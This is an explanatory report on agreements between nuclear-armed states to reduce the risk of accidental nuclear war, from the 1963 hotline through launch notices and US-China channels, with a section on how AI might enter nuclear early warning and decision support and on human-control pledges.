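# Leader-level talks between nuclear-armed states on nuclear risk and military AI: what has been agreed

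## What leaders can agree on, and where AI enters nuclear decisions

Since 1963 the leaders of nuclear-armed states have set up direct lines between capitals, promised to warn each other of missile tests and issued joint declarations, all to keep a nuclear war from starting by accident or misjudgement. They have put very little in writing about military artificial intelligence (AI). Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Donald Trump and Xi reached what the American side describes as a spoken understanding on AI in military decisions in November 2026. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk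 Reduction* (2026). Governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, as Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observes, but they have made no formal commitment to renounce one.

### The nine arsenals

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not confirm it. Most publish little about the size of their arsenals, so researchers estimate it from satellite images, official statements and the amount of plutonium and highly enriched uranium each state has probably made. The figures below are for the start of 2026 and come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a tally that the Federation of American Scientists updates as estimates change. "Deployed" warheads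 are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile also includes warheads in storage, and the total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling as well.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
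| India | a few at most | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | about 4,000 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The danger of accidental war depends as much on how ready warheads are to launch as on how many there are. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, believe that China still stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. Because China would have to join these warheads to missiles before launching them, it would have more time to discover that an alarm was false. However, the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many at higher readiness.

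### Risk reduction, arms control and the forms of agreement

Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type or deployment of weapons, usually with verification, which lets each party check the other's compliance. One example was New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces and expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Nuclear risk reduction covers steps that make nuclear use by accident, misjudgement or escalation less likely, whether or not anyone gives up a weapon. In September 2024, for example, China notified the United States, France and some other countries, but not Japan or the Philippines, before it test-fired a long-range missile from Hainan Island. Such a notice is a confidence-building measure because it lets foreign radar crews know in advance that the launch is not an attack.

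Risk reduction is the easier of the two to start. China's traditional position is that it will not negotiate arms control with Washington or Moscow until both have cut deeply, and a warning of a missile test requires no cuts from anyone. (Xi did not repeat that position in Shenzhen, as the Arms Control Association noted.)

Leaders can make agreements in several forms, some more binding than others. A treaty creates duties in international law, and in the United States it needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement can also bind the country, but a president can make one without that vote. A political declaration, such as the Shenzhen statement, is a public statement of intent that creates no legal duty. Governments can also make matching unilateral pledges, in which each announces what it will do and expects the other to do likewise. Either can reverse course without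 breaking an agreement. The least binding form is a spoken understanding that one side reports, often in a readout, which is a government's own summary of a meeting and does not need the other side's approval.

Perry World House doubts that the Cold War treaty model can work among three large nuclear powers. It adds that polarised politics in the democracies and strongman rule elsewhere could block treaties or their implementation. If that is right, most new agreements will take the lighter forms, which are quicker to make and easier to abandon, although treaties can lapse too, as New START did.

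An agreement is "leader-level" if a head of state or government signed, announced or ordered it, even if officials negotiated the entire text.

### From detection to launch

The purpose of most of these agreements is clearer once you know how a decision to use nuclear weapons is made. The American procedure is the best documented. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), a missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. If the president wants to fire before the incoming warheads land, all the steps described below have to happen within that time.

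*Detection.* Infrared satellites pick up a rocket's hot plume soon after launch, and radars later track the missile in flight. These sensors and the analysts who interpret their data make up the early-warning system. The radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' notice, and the satellites that followed gave 25 to 30 minutes for missiles launched from land.

*Assessment.* Officers then judge whether the signal is an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) quotes the American rule, which is to draw on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", such as infrared and radar. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, is in charge. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how its director called the sensor sites at once during the Cold War, while the Pentagon opened a conference line to the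 main command posts.

*Conference.* Conference calls to assess alarms were routine. There were 1,500 to 2,000 a year in 1979 and 1980, according to a Senate report cited in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023), and fewer than 100 a year concerned a possible threat to North America. A more serious alarm led to a threat assessment conference with senior commanders. The highest level was a missile attack conference, which included the president and had never been convened by 1980. Today, the president would hear an assessment and a set of options from the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to listen, weigh the options and decide.

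*Order.* Only the president can order a nuclear strike. A military aide carries a case with prepared war plans, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps with him. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Officers must obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service notes that doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

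*Launch.* Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, passes the order to missile crews, submarines and bombers. Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled after launch. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that the United States and Russia each keep hundreds of warheads that they can launch within minutes of an order.

The president need not hurry, because submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike and bombers can take off early and wait. Critics of prompt launch therefore want to remove the option, so that a president would have to wait for better information. Defenders of the option answer that no president would mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack, and that an enemy is less likely to strike if it cannot rule out a fast reply. So far no false alarm has led to a launch, which fits the defenders' view, but the alarms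 of 1979 and 1980 went further up the chain of command than that view would suggest.

### Where AI could enter

Automation in nuclear command and control is older than modern AI. Command and control covers the people, sensors, communications and procedures behind a decision to use nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders. If a few officers in a deep bunker had lost contact with the leaders and nuclear weapons were exploding, they could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missile silos, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

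Machine-learning software could be used well before a launch. In early warning, it could classify sensor signals as a test, a space launch or an attack, and an error there would affect every later step. The two-sensor rule protects less well against a fault in software that merges the two data streams than against one faulty sensor. In intelligence analysis, software could search satellite images and intercepted messages for signs that an adversary is preparing to strike, days before any launch. The results could then shape how commanders interpret the next alarm.

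Decision support means software that gathers, ranks or interprets information, or suggests options, for a human who decides. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Such software is attractive when a president has ten minutes to decide, but he would have little chance in that time to ask how it reached its ranking. AI could also help to route and authenticate messages. The US Congress addressed this in the 2025 defence act, which says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards and lists the validation of messages from command authorities among them.

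The last way AI can enter nuclear decisions is through software outside nuclear command. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Russia has fired its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine with conventional warheads, but the missile can also carry nuclear ones. Software that chose targets for a strike like India's, or identified an incoming missile like the Oreshnik, could start a nuclear crisis even if it had no control over nuclear weapons.

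Every nuclear-armed state keeps its command system secret, so it is uncertain how much these systems use AI. Kristensen and Korda report the common assumption that AI now serves mainly in maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and is not used in targeting, crisis advice or launch authority. No government has opened its systems to let others confirm this.

The wording of a pledge therefore matters. A human-control pledge, a promise that humans and not AI will decide on nuclear use, covers the order to use nuclear weapons. The United States went further in its 2022 nuclear policy review, promising a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision, which includes the attack warnings that inform it.

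### What people did when the screens were wrong

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at American command posts showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Ten fighters took off, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post left without him on board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles after six minutes, and leaders decided against retaliation. Radar crews also saw no missiles. Simulated attack data had entered the live system and caused the false alarm. Early press accounts blamed someone who loaded the wrong training tape, but NORAD's commander later conceded that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

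Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to President Jimmy Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Sources disagree about how much the political mood helped. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, tensions were low and the officers were sceptical from the start, but the National Security Archive describes relations as already strained.

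A cheap computer chip caused another false alarm on 3 June 1980, which Podvig has reconstructed almost minute by minute from declassified papers. A display at Strategic Air Command, the headquarters of the bomber force, showed two missiles, then 200. Two minutes after the first reading, the command's duty officer sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD reported all clear a minute later, but the Pentagon still opened a conference at minute 14 and raised it to a threat assessment conference at minute 24. The alert ended after 33 minutes. According to Kimball, this was also the night a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with news of 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Older accounts date the call to 1979.

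The Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, when tension was high over American plans to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). A new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the early-warning bunker, correctly judged the computer's alarm to be false. He reasoned that the United States would start a war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the older ground radars showed nothing, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Several higher command posts would have judged the signal before anyone gave an order, so the popular story that he alone prevented a war is overstated.

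In the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, people responded well because they had something to weigh against the warning on the screen: a second sensor, a reason to distrust the equipment, or an idea of what a real attack would look like. In June 1980 people also had the sensor data, but they followed their checklists anyway. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop guarantees very little, and asks what would have happened if the false numbers had come as an assessment from a sophisticated AI. Calling NORAD would not help if NORAD did not know how its own software had produced the warning. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, was more hopeful, concluding that "human safeguards" would stop any irreversible step. The record supports him only as long as people can check the machine by some other means.

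### Five questions for any agreement

A promise between leaders may change what happens in those minutes, or it may change nothing. Five questions help to tell which.

1. **Is there an agreed text?** The presidents in Shenzhen issued a single statement. Where each government publishes only its own readout, the two can differ on what the leaders accepted.
2. **Does it name a specific action?** A duty to announce missile tests tells an officer what to do and when. A commitment to "maintaining strategic stability", which the three presidents also made, does not.
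3. **Does it create a working body or channel?** Officials then have somewhere to take a problem when their leaders are not speaking.
4. **Can the other side check it?** Satellites can count missile silos. They cannot show what software runs in a command post, and this is the hardest of the five questions for any promise about AI.
5. **Did it survive a crisis or a change of leader?** Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. China let its arms control talks with the United States lapse after one meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

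## The Washington-Moscow hotline and the warning agreements that followed, 1963 to 1988

Between 1963 and 1988, Washington and Moscow made six main agreements to keep an accident or misunderstanding from turning into nuclear war. The first created a direct line between the two leaders. The later ones oblige each side to report nuclear accidents, announce missile launches, consult in a crisis and keep its warships from harassing the other's. The leaders themselves signed only the 1973 agreement. Russia and the United States still exchange launch notices under the 1988 agreement, despite the war in Ukraine and the end of New START. American attempts to build similar channels with China have been much less successful.

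### A teletype line between two capitals

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev negotiated largely by letter. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a long letter offering a way to end the crisis. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate it, encode it and cable it in parts, and Kennedy's advisers waited about 12 hours for the full text. Moscow radio broadcast a second, tougher message the next morning, before Kennedy had answered the first. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that he gave his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. When Khrushchev decided to withdraw the missiles, he announced it on the radio to save time.

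The idea of a direct line predated the Cuban missile crisis. The United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962, and the Soviet Union proposed something similar in July, according to the history printed with the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). Both proposals were part of plans for general disarmament, and the Soviet government would not separate its measures from the rest of its plan. In December, after the crisis, the United States offered the communications link on its own. Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, the two countries' delegates to a disarmament conference in Geneva, signed the memorandum on 20 June 1963. The White House (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

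The memorandum mainly requires each government to keep its end of the link working at all times and to deliver any message promptly to its head of government. Neither government has to send a message or answer one. The American negotiators had thought it unnecessary to list the emergencies in which a leader should use the line.

The hotline carried text, although films show it as a red telephone. Operators typed messages on teleprinters, the Americans in English and the Soviets in Russian, and translators worked at the receiving end. Text leaves an exact record and spares leaders the risk of mishearing each other or answering in anger. The main circuit was a cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. Operators coordinated with each other over a radio circuit through Tangier and could switch messages to it if the cable failed. Each side gave the other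 four sets of teleprinters that printed the giver's alphabet. Each government also prepared tapes for encrypting the messages and delivered them to the other's terminal through its own embassy in the other's capital.

The line opened on 30 August 1963. Operators at the two ends took turns testing it every hour. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, and the Soviets sent passages from Chekhov. The tests showed that the equipment worked and kept the operators in practice even when months passed without a real message.

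A bulldozer driver cut the cable near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits. The *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union, in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists, required them to keep the old circuits until the new ones worked. The new circuits were not ready until 1978. The *Memorandum of Understanding on the Direct Communications Link* (1984) added facsimile machines, so that a leader could send a map or a photograph. The American terminal is in the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

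### What leaders sent in 1967 and 1973

The line's first serious use came on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that morning, and the two exchanged about 20 messages during the six-day war. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Soviet ships were watching the carriers and might have taken the launch for an entry into the war, the kind of misreading the negotiators of 1963 had wanted to prevent.

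Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson replied that he was pressing Israel to stop, and moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The hotline helped because Johnson could answer the threat quickly and give Kosygin some evidence that a ceasefire was coming.

In the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, Leonid Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon used the hotline to argue over a broken ceasefire, but the most dangerous message of the war was delivered by telephone. On the evening of 24 October, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, read Henry Kissinger, Nixon's secretary of state, a letter from Brezhnev warning that the Soviet Union might send forces to Egypt on its own if the Americans would not join it. Before anyone replied, Kissinger and other senior officials raised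 the alert level of American forces around the world, including nuclear forces. The hotline was working throughout, but faster delivery of messages did not ensure that officials would reply before acting.

### What each agreement obliges a party to do

| Agreement | Who signed it, and where | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum, June 1963 | Disarmament delegates, Geneva | Keep the line working and deliver messages promptly |
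| Nuclear accidents, September 1971 | Secretary of state and Soviet foreign minister, Washington | Report accidents, unexplained warning signals and some missile launches |
| Incidents at Sea, May 1972 | US navy secretary and Soviet navy chief, Moscow summit | Avoid collisions and mock attacks, and review incidents every year |
| Prevention of Nuclear War, June 1973 | Nixon and Brezhnev, Washington summit | Consult at once if nuclear war threatens |
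| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, September 1987 | Secretary of state and Soviet foreign minister, Washington | Run a centre and send agreed notices through it |
| Launch notification, May 1988 | Secretary of state and Soviet foreign minister, Moscow summit | Announce every long-range ballistic missile launch at least 24 hours ahead |

The 1971 agreement grew out of a working group at the first talks on limiting long-range missiles. If a weapon might explode by accident or without authority and this could lead to nuclear war, its owner must tell the other side immediately and try to disarm or destroy the weapon. Each side must also report at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or if something interferes with those systems. The full text, in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), makes the hotline the main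 channel for such urgent reports. The duty to report a warning signal applies only if the event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war", and the side that receives the signal must judge that for itself. An American officer facing the false alarms of 1979 or 1980 would have had to decide within minutes whether to tell Moscow that his own system might be wrong. The same duty would apply today if faulty AI produced the signal.

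The Incidents at Sea agreement has little to do with nuclear weapons directly, but ships that carried them were colliding. Soviet and American crews spent much of the 1960s bumping each other's hulls and flying mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making low passes near the carrier USS *Essex* crashed into the sea and killed its crew, as Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, recounts. The agreement is a list of things that captains and pilots must or must not do:

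- Ships must stay well clear of each other and must not disrupt the other side's formations.
- Ships following another navy must not embarrass or endanger the vessels they are watching.
- Nobody may simulate an attack, fire objects towards a passing ship or shine lights on its bridge.
- Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships.
- Each side must announce dangerous activities on the high seas, as a rule three to five days ahead.

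Complaints go through naval attachés, and officers from both navies meet once a year to discuss them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships. The Soviet side wanted minimum distances in metres, but the Americans refused because they preferred general rules of good seamanship. Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, describes that dispute as still unresolved 45 years later.

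Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War during Brezhnev's visit to the United States in June 1973. It is the only one of the six agreements signed by the leaders, and also the vaguest. Alpha History's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* says the agreement "contains few specifics". Both sides promised not to threaten or use force where that might endanger peace, and to begin urgent consultations if their relations, or relations with other countries, seemed to risk a nuclear conflict. The agreement left the right of self-defence and duties to allies untouched. It named no officials to meet and set no deadline, so it gave neither government a procedure to follow when the October war began four months later. Washington raised its alert several hours before it answered Brezhnev.

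Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea agreement as navy secretary. At their Geneva summit in 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev asked experts to explore the idea, and at Reykjavik in 1986 they agreed to open formal negotiations. Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement in Washington on 15 September 1987. The centres opened on 1 April 1988, one in the State Department and the other in Moscow. Russia's defence ministry now runs the Moscow centre.

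According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), the centres send notices required by arms control treaties and other agreements, and are not meant to manage crises. Either side may also send extra messages as a sign of goodwill. The staff meet their counterparts at least once a year. The two governments can add new kinds of notice without negotiating a new agreement, and in 2013 they decided to use the centres for warnings about cyber incidents. Russia Matters records that Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against hacking the American election, but press accounts at the time said the message went over the centres' link. The use of that existing link for cyber warnings is a closer precedent than the leaders' hotline for the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up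 in September 2026.

Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the launch-notification agreement in Moscow on 31 May 1988, during Reagan's visit. Its preamble, which Russian Life (2009) reproduces, gives the aim as preventing nuclear war caused by "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". The 1971 agreement had covered only launches that left a country's territory in the direction of the other party. The new one required each side to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction.

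### One launch notice from plan to receipt

On 28 August 2026 Russia's defence ministry announced that a mobile launcher had fired an intercontinental missile from Plesetsk, in the north-west, to the Kura test range on the Kamchatka Peninsula. The flight covered more than 6,700 kilometres, according to *Russian Military Conducts Mobile ICBM Test* (The Moscow Times, 2026). The 1988 agreement requires notice of such a launch, but the 1971 agreement would not have, because the missile came down inside Russia. Outsiders cannot follow this particular notice, since messages between the centres are confidential unless both sides decide otherwise, but a launch like it requires the following steps.

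First, the missile forces choose a date, a launch area and an impact area. They give the impact area as coordinates, either the corners of a zone or the centre and radius of a circle, and they can make it as large as they like. A launch from a submarine needs only a rough location, such as a named sea or a quarter of an ocean, which protects the submarine's hiding place. The notice does not have to name the type of missile. (The ministry did not name it in August either.)

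The centre in Moscow then puts these details into a notice in Russian, using a format both sides have agreed. Before sending it, the Moscow operators exchange typed messages with Washington on a separate service channel to check that the other end is ready. The encrypted notice travels by satellite. In 1988 it went by fax, and the embassies delivered the encryption keys on floppy disks. Scanned files replaced the fax in the mid-1990s.

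Notice of a launch must reach Washington at least 24 hours beforehand. State Department staff, who work in shifts around the clock, translate the notice and pass it to the military and the intelligence agencies. It stays valid for four days from the planned date, so a short weather delay does not require a second notice.

When the missile takes off, American infrared satellites detect its plume, as they would in an attack. Analysts can then check whether the signal matches the notice, which described one launch from a given area, on a given day, toward Kamchatka. A launch from a different region, or a missile flying north over the pole, would not match. In theory an attacker could send a false notice to disguise a first missile, but it could hardly disguise a barrage that way.

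The notice therefore gives officers information to compare with what their screens show. It also comes from people in another country, through equipment separate from the American satellites. A fault in American warning software would not change the notice, and would keep it from reaching the analysts only if the same software also handled incoming notices.

### Evidence that the agreements worked

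The best-known figures are for incidents at sea. Pedrozo reports that incidents between the US and Soviet navies fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the 1972 agreement. He took the numbers from an article by a retired American admiral. According to Bogart's review of *Incidents at Sea*, a later book by the historian David Winkler, the book lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including encounters with Chinese forces. The book covers the period up to 2016, so this is about seven a year. At 40 a year the total would have passed 300 by 1980, so the two counts must define an incident differently.

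Both figures, and accounts from people who ran the navy, still suggest that incidents fell. John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that the number was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain some of the fall, but the Soviet fleet was also growing, and more ships at sea should have meant more collisions. During the October 1973 war, nearly 150 Soviet and American warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident.

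The annual review meeting may have mattered as much as the rules. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Soviet ships and aircraft harassed the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea, eight times by the American count. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review in Moscow. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, talked his superiors out of it. He argued that if the Americans stayed away, the Soviets could claim a breach and demand a new negotiation. The review was also where the Americans were supposed to raise complaints. The delegation went but declined the usual lavish outings. Its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings,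 "those practices stopped". The US Navy in turn changed the way its fighters approached Soviet bombers.

Eleven other NATO members eventually signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Neither these nor the American agreement ended dangerous flying. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. The yearly reviews have sometimes stopped for several years, but one took place in Rhode Island in July 2017, when relations were already poor.

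The main evidence on the risk reduction centres is the number of messages they carried. New START required a notice whenever a missile or bomber entered or left service, among other changes, and the Russian International Affairs Council notes that the two sides sent these continuously. By the State Department's count, they had exchanged more than 25,000 by early 2023, or about six a day since 2011. This shows that the link worked every day, whether relations were good or bad, but not that any message prevented a war, which probably no statistic could show.

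Putin suspended Russia's part in New START in February 2023, and the treaty's notices stopped. When the treaty expired in February 2026, Trump had not accepted Putin's offer to keep its main limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). A Russian military analyst, Korotchenko, told the state news agency TASS that the two countries should still exchange launch notices. The 1988 agreement, which is separate from New START, gave them a legal basis for doing so. In August 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said it sends such notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis, according to the state outlet RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) also describes both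 countries as carrying out the 1988 agreement.

The centres, which usually handle routine paperwork, also carried a warning on 21 November 2024, when Russia first fired its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia had sent Washington an automatic warning 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed a brief notice through the nuclear risk reduction channel. The 1988 agreement did not require this warning, because the Oreshnik's range is too short. A day earlier, Peskov had said that the presidents' hotline was not in use.

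The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* points out that neither the hotline nor the centres arose from a formal treaty. They had no expiry date and did not depend on agreed weapon limits, which may be why they have outlasted treaties that took far more effort to negotiate.

### The lines to Beijing

The United States tried to repeat some of this with China. In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed a maritime consultation agreement, which provides for meetings about safety at sea but contains no rules of conduct like those of 1972. That spring the governments also set up a telephone line between the presidents, which Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin used in May to discuss India's nuclear tests. A line between the defence ministries followed in 2008.

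These are voice lines, on which one side asks for a call and the other decides whether to take it. They were first seriously tested in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. Washington said the bombing was a mistake. Jiang did not speak to Clinton for about a week afterward.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its crew for 11 days. For hours after the collision, senior Chinese officials did not take calls from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. He eventually negotiated the crew's release through ordinary diplomacy. The two countries did not hold a special meeting under their maritime consultation agreement until September, when they met in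 Guam.

China cancelled its maritime consultation meetings with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It apparently did not share the worry that had sent the American navy to Moscow in 1980, when a lawyer feared that staying away would look like a breach. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China refused. That summer Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, declined to meet Austin in Singapore. The Pentagon said that since 2021 China had turned down or ignored more than a dozen requests for talks with senior leaders.

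Beijing gave a reason each time. Its defence ministry said shooting down the balloon was irresponsible and had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation. In Li's case, officials pointed to the sanctions Washington had imposed on him in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, and asked how the two could talk as equals while they remained in place.

These objections stem from a broader one, that a crisis line would make American intelligence missions near China's coast safer and so, from Beijing's point of view, easier to continue. Most dangerous encounters happen there. The Chinese government wants the American ships and aircraft to leave, and Li told the Singapore conference that this was the way to avoid accidents. Chinese analysts compare a crisis line to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. Soviet commanders had less reason to think this way in 1972, because they wanted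 the same freedom of the seas for their own ships, which were operating off American coasts. Pedrozo, who advised the Pentagon during the talks on the 1998 agreement, thinks the American and Chinese positions on the law of the sea cannot be reconciled.

Foreign specialists add that in a crisis, a Chinese officer may have no authority to say anything until the party leadership has settled its position, so an unanswered phone may mean that nobody has instructions yet. Chinese officials do not usually offer this explanation. It fits the first hours after the 2001 collision but not 2023, when the ministry publicly defended its refusal.

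### Does a channel need two willing sides?

The calls of 1999, 2001 and 2023 support the common view that a hotline helps only if both sides want to use it. In each case the equipment or the diplomatic contacts existed, but the Chinese side chose not to talk or was not ready to. Willingness can change with the danger, however. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that China feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. Li took that call and another in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. China answered when it thought it might be in danger itself, but it saw the conversation Washington wanted about the balloon in 2023 as a favour to the Americans.

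The claim is also weaker for notices than for conversations. A launch notice works even if nobody replies, and a government that has promised to send one can't stay silent without breaking an agreement. Governments still need some willingness to communicate, as Russia showed when it stopped the New START notices. But that willingness has to exist when they make the agreement and then continue as habit, which is easier than finding it again in the first hour of a crisis.

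China has agreed to exchange launch notices with one country, Russia, so it does not object to the practice in principle. It has no similar agreement with the United States and does not belong to the Hague Code of Conduct, under which 145 countries announce missile and space launches. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine launched what appeared to be a ballistic missile towards the Pacific, as Jiji Press reported in *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches*. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that China had told them beforehand. The US State Department complained that its notice came only a few hours ahead and contained too little detail.

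In August the United States and 40 other governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches, the minimum Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1988. They also asked for the general class of the missile, the launch area, the time window and the direction of flight, according to the Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). China's ambassador called the appeal political and said that China had given its earlier notices voluntarily and was not bound by them to give more.

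## The matching withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons by Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin, 1991 to 1992

In the autumn of 1991, the American and Soviet presidents promised to give up thousands of nuclear weapons without negotiating and signing a text, unlike in the agreements with Moscow described so far. On 27 September, George H. W. Bush announced what the United States would withdraw and destroy, and what he wanted Moscow to do in return. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with his own list on 5 October. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, added further pledges in January 1992. These announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

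The withdrawals dealt mainly with short-range nuclear weapons, also called tactical or non-strategic: artillery shells, land mines, battlefield missiles, torpedoes, depth charges and bombs for fighter aircraft. The treaties of the time limited long-range weapons but did not cover most short-range ones. Many of the short-range weapons were small, and the Soviet army had spread them among units across a country that was breaking up.

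### Why the presidents did not negotiate a treaty

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev and held him in Crimea for three days. Bush told the public that the attempted coup had not put Americans at greater risk of nuclear attack. In private he and his advisers had been seriously concerned about Soviet control of the weapons, according to Susan Koch, a former American arms control official. She thinks they may have worried even more about the likely independence of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, each of which would inherit the warheads on its territory.

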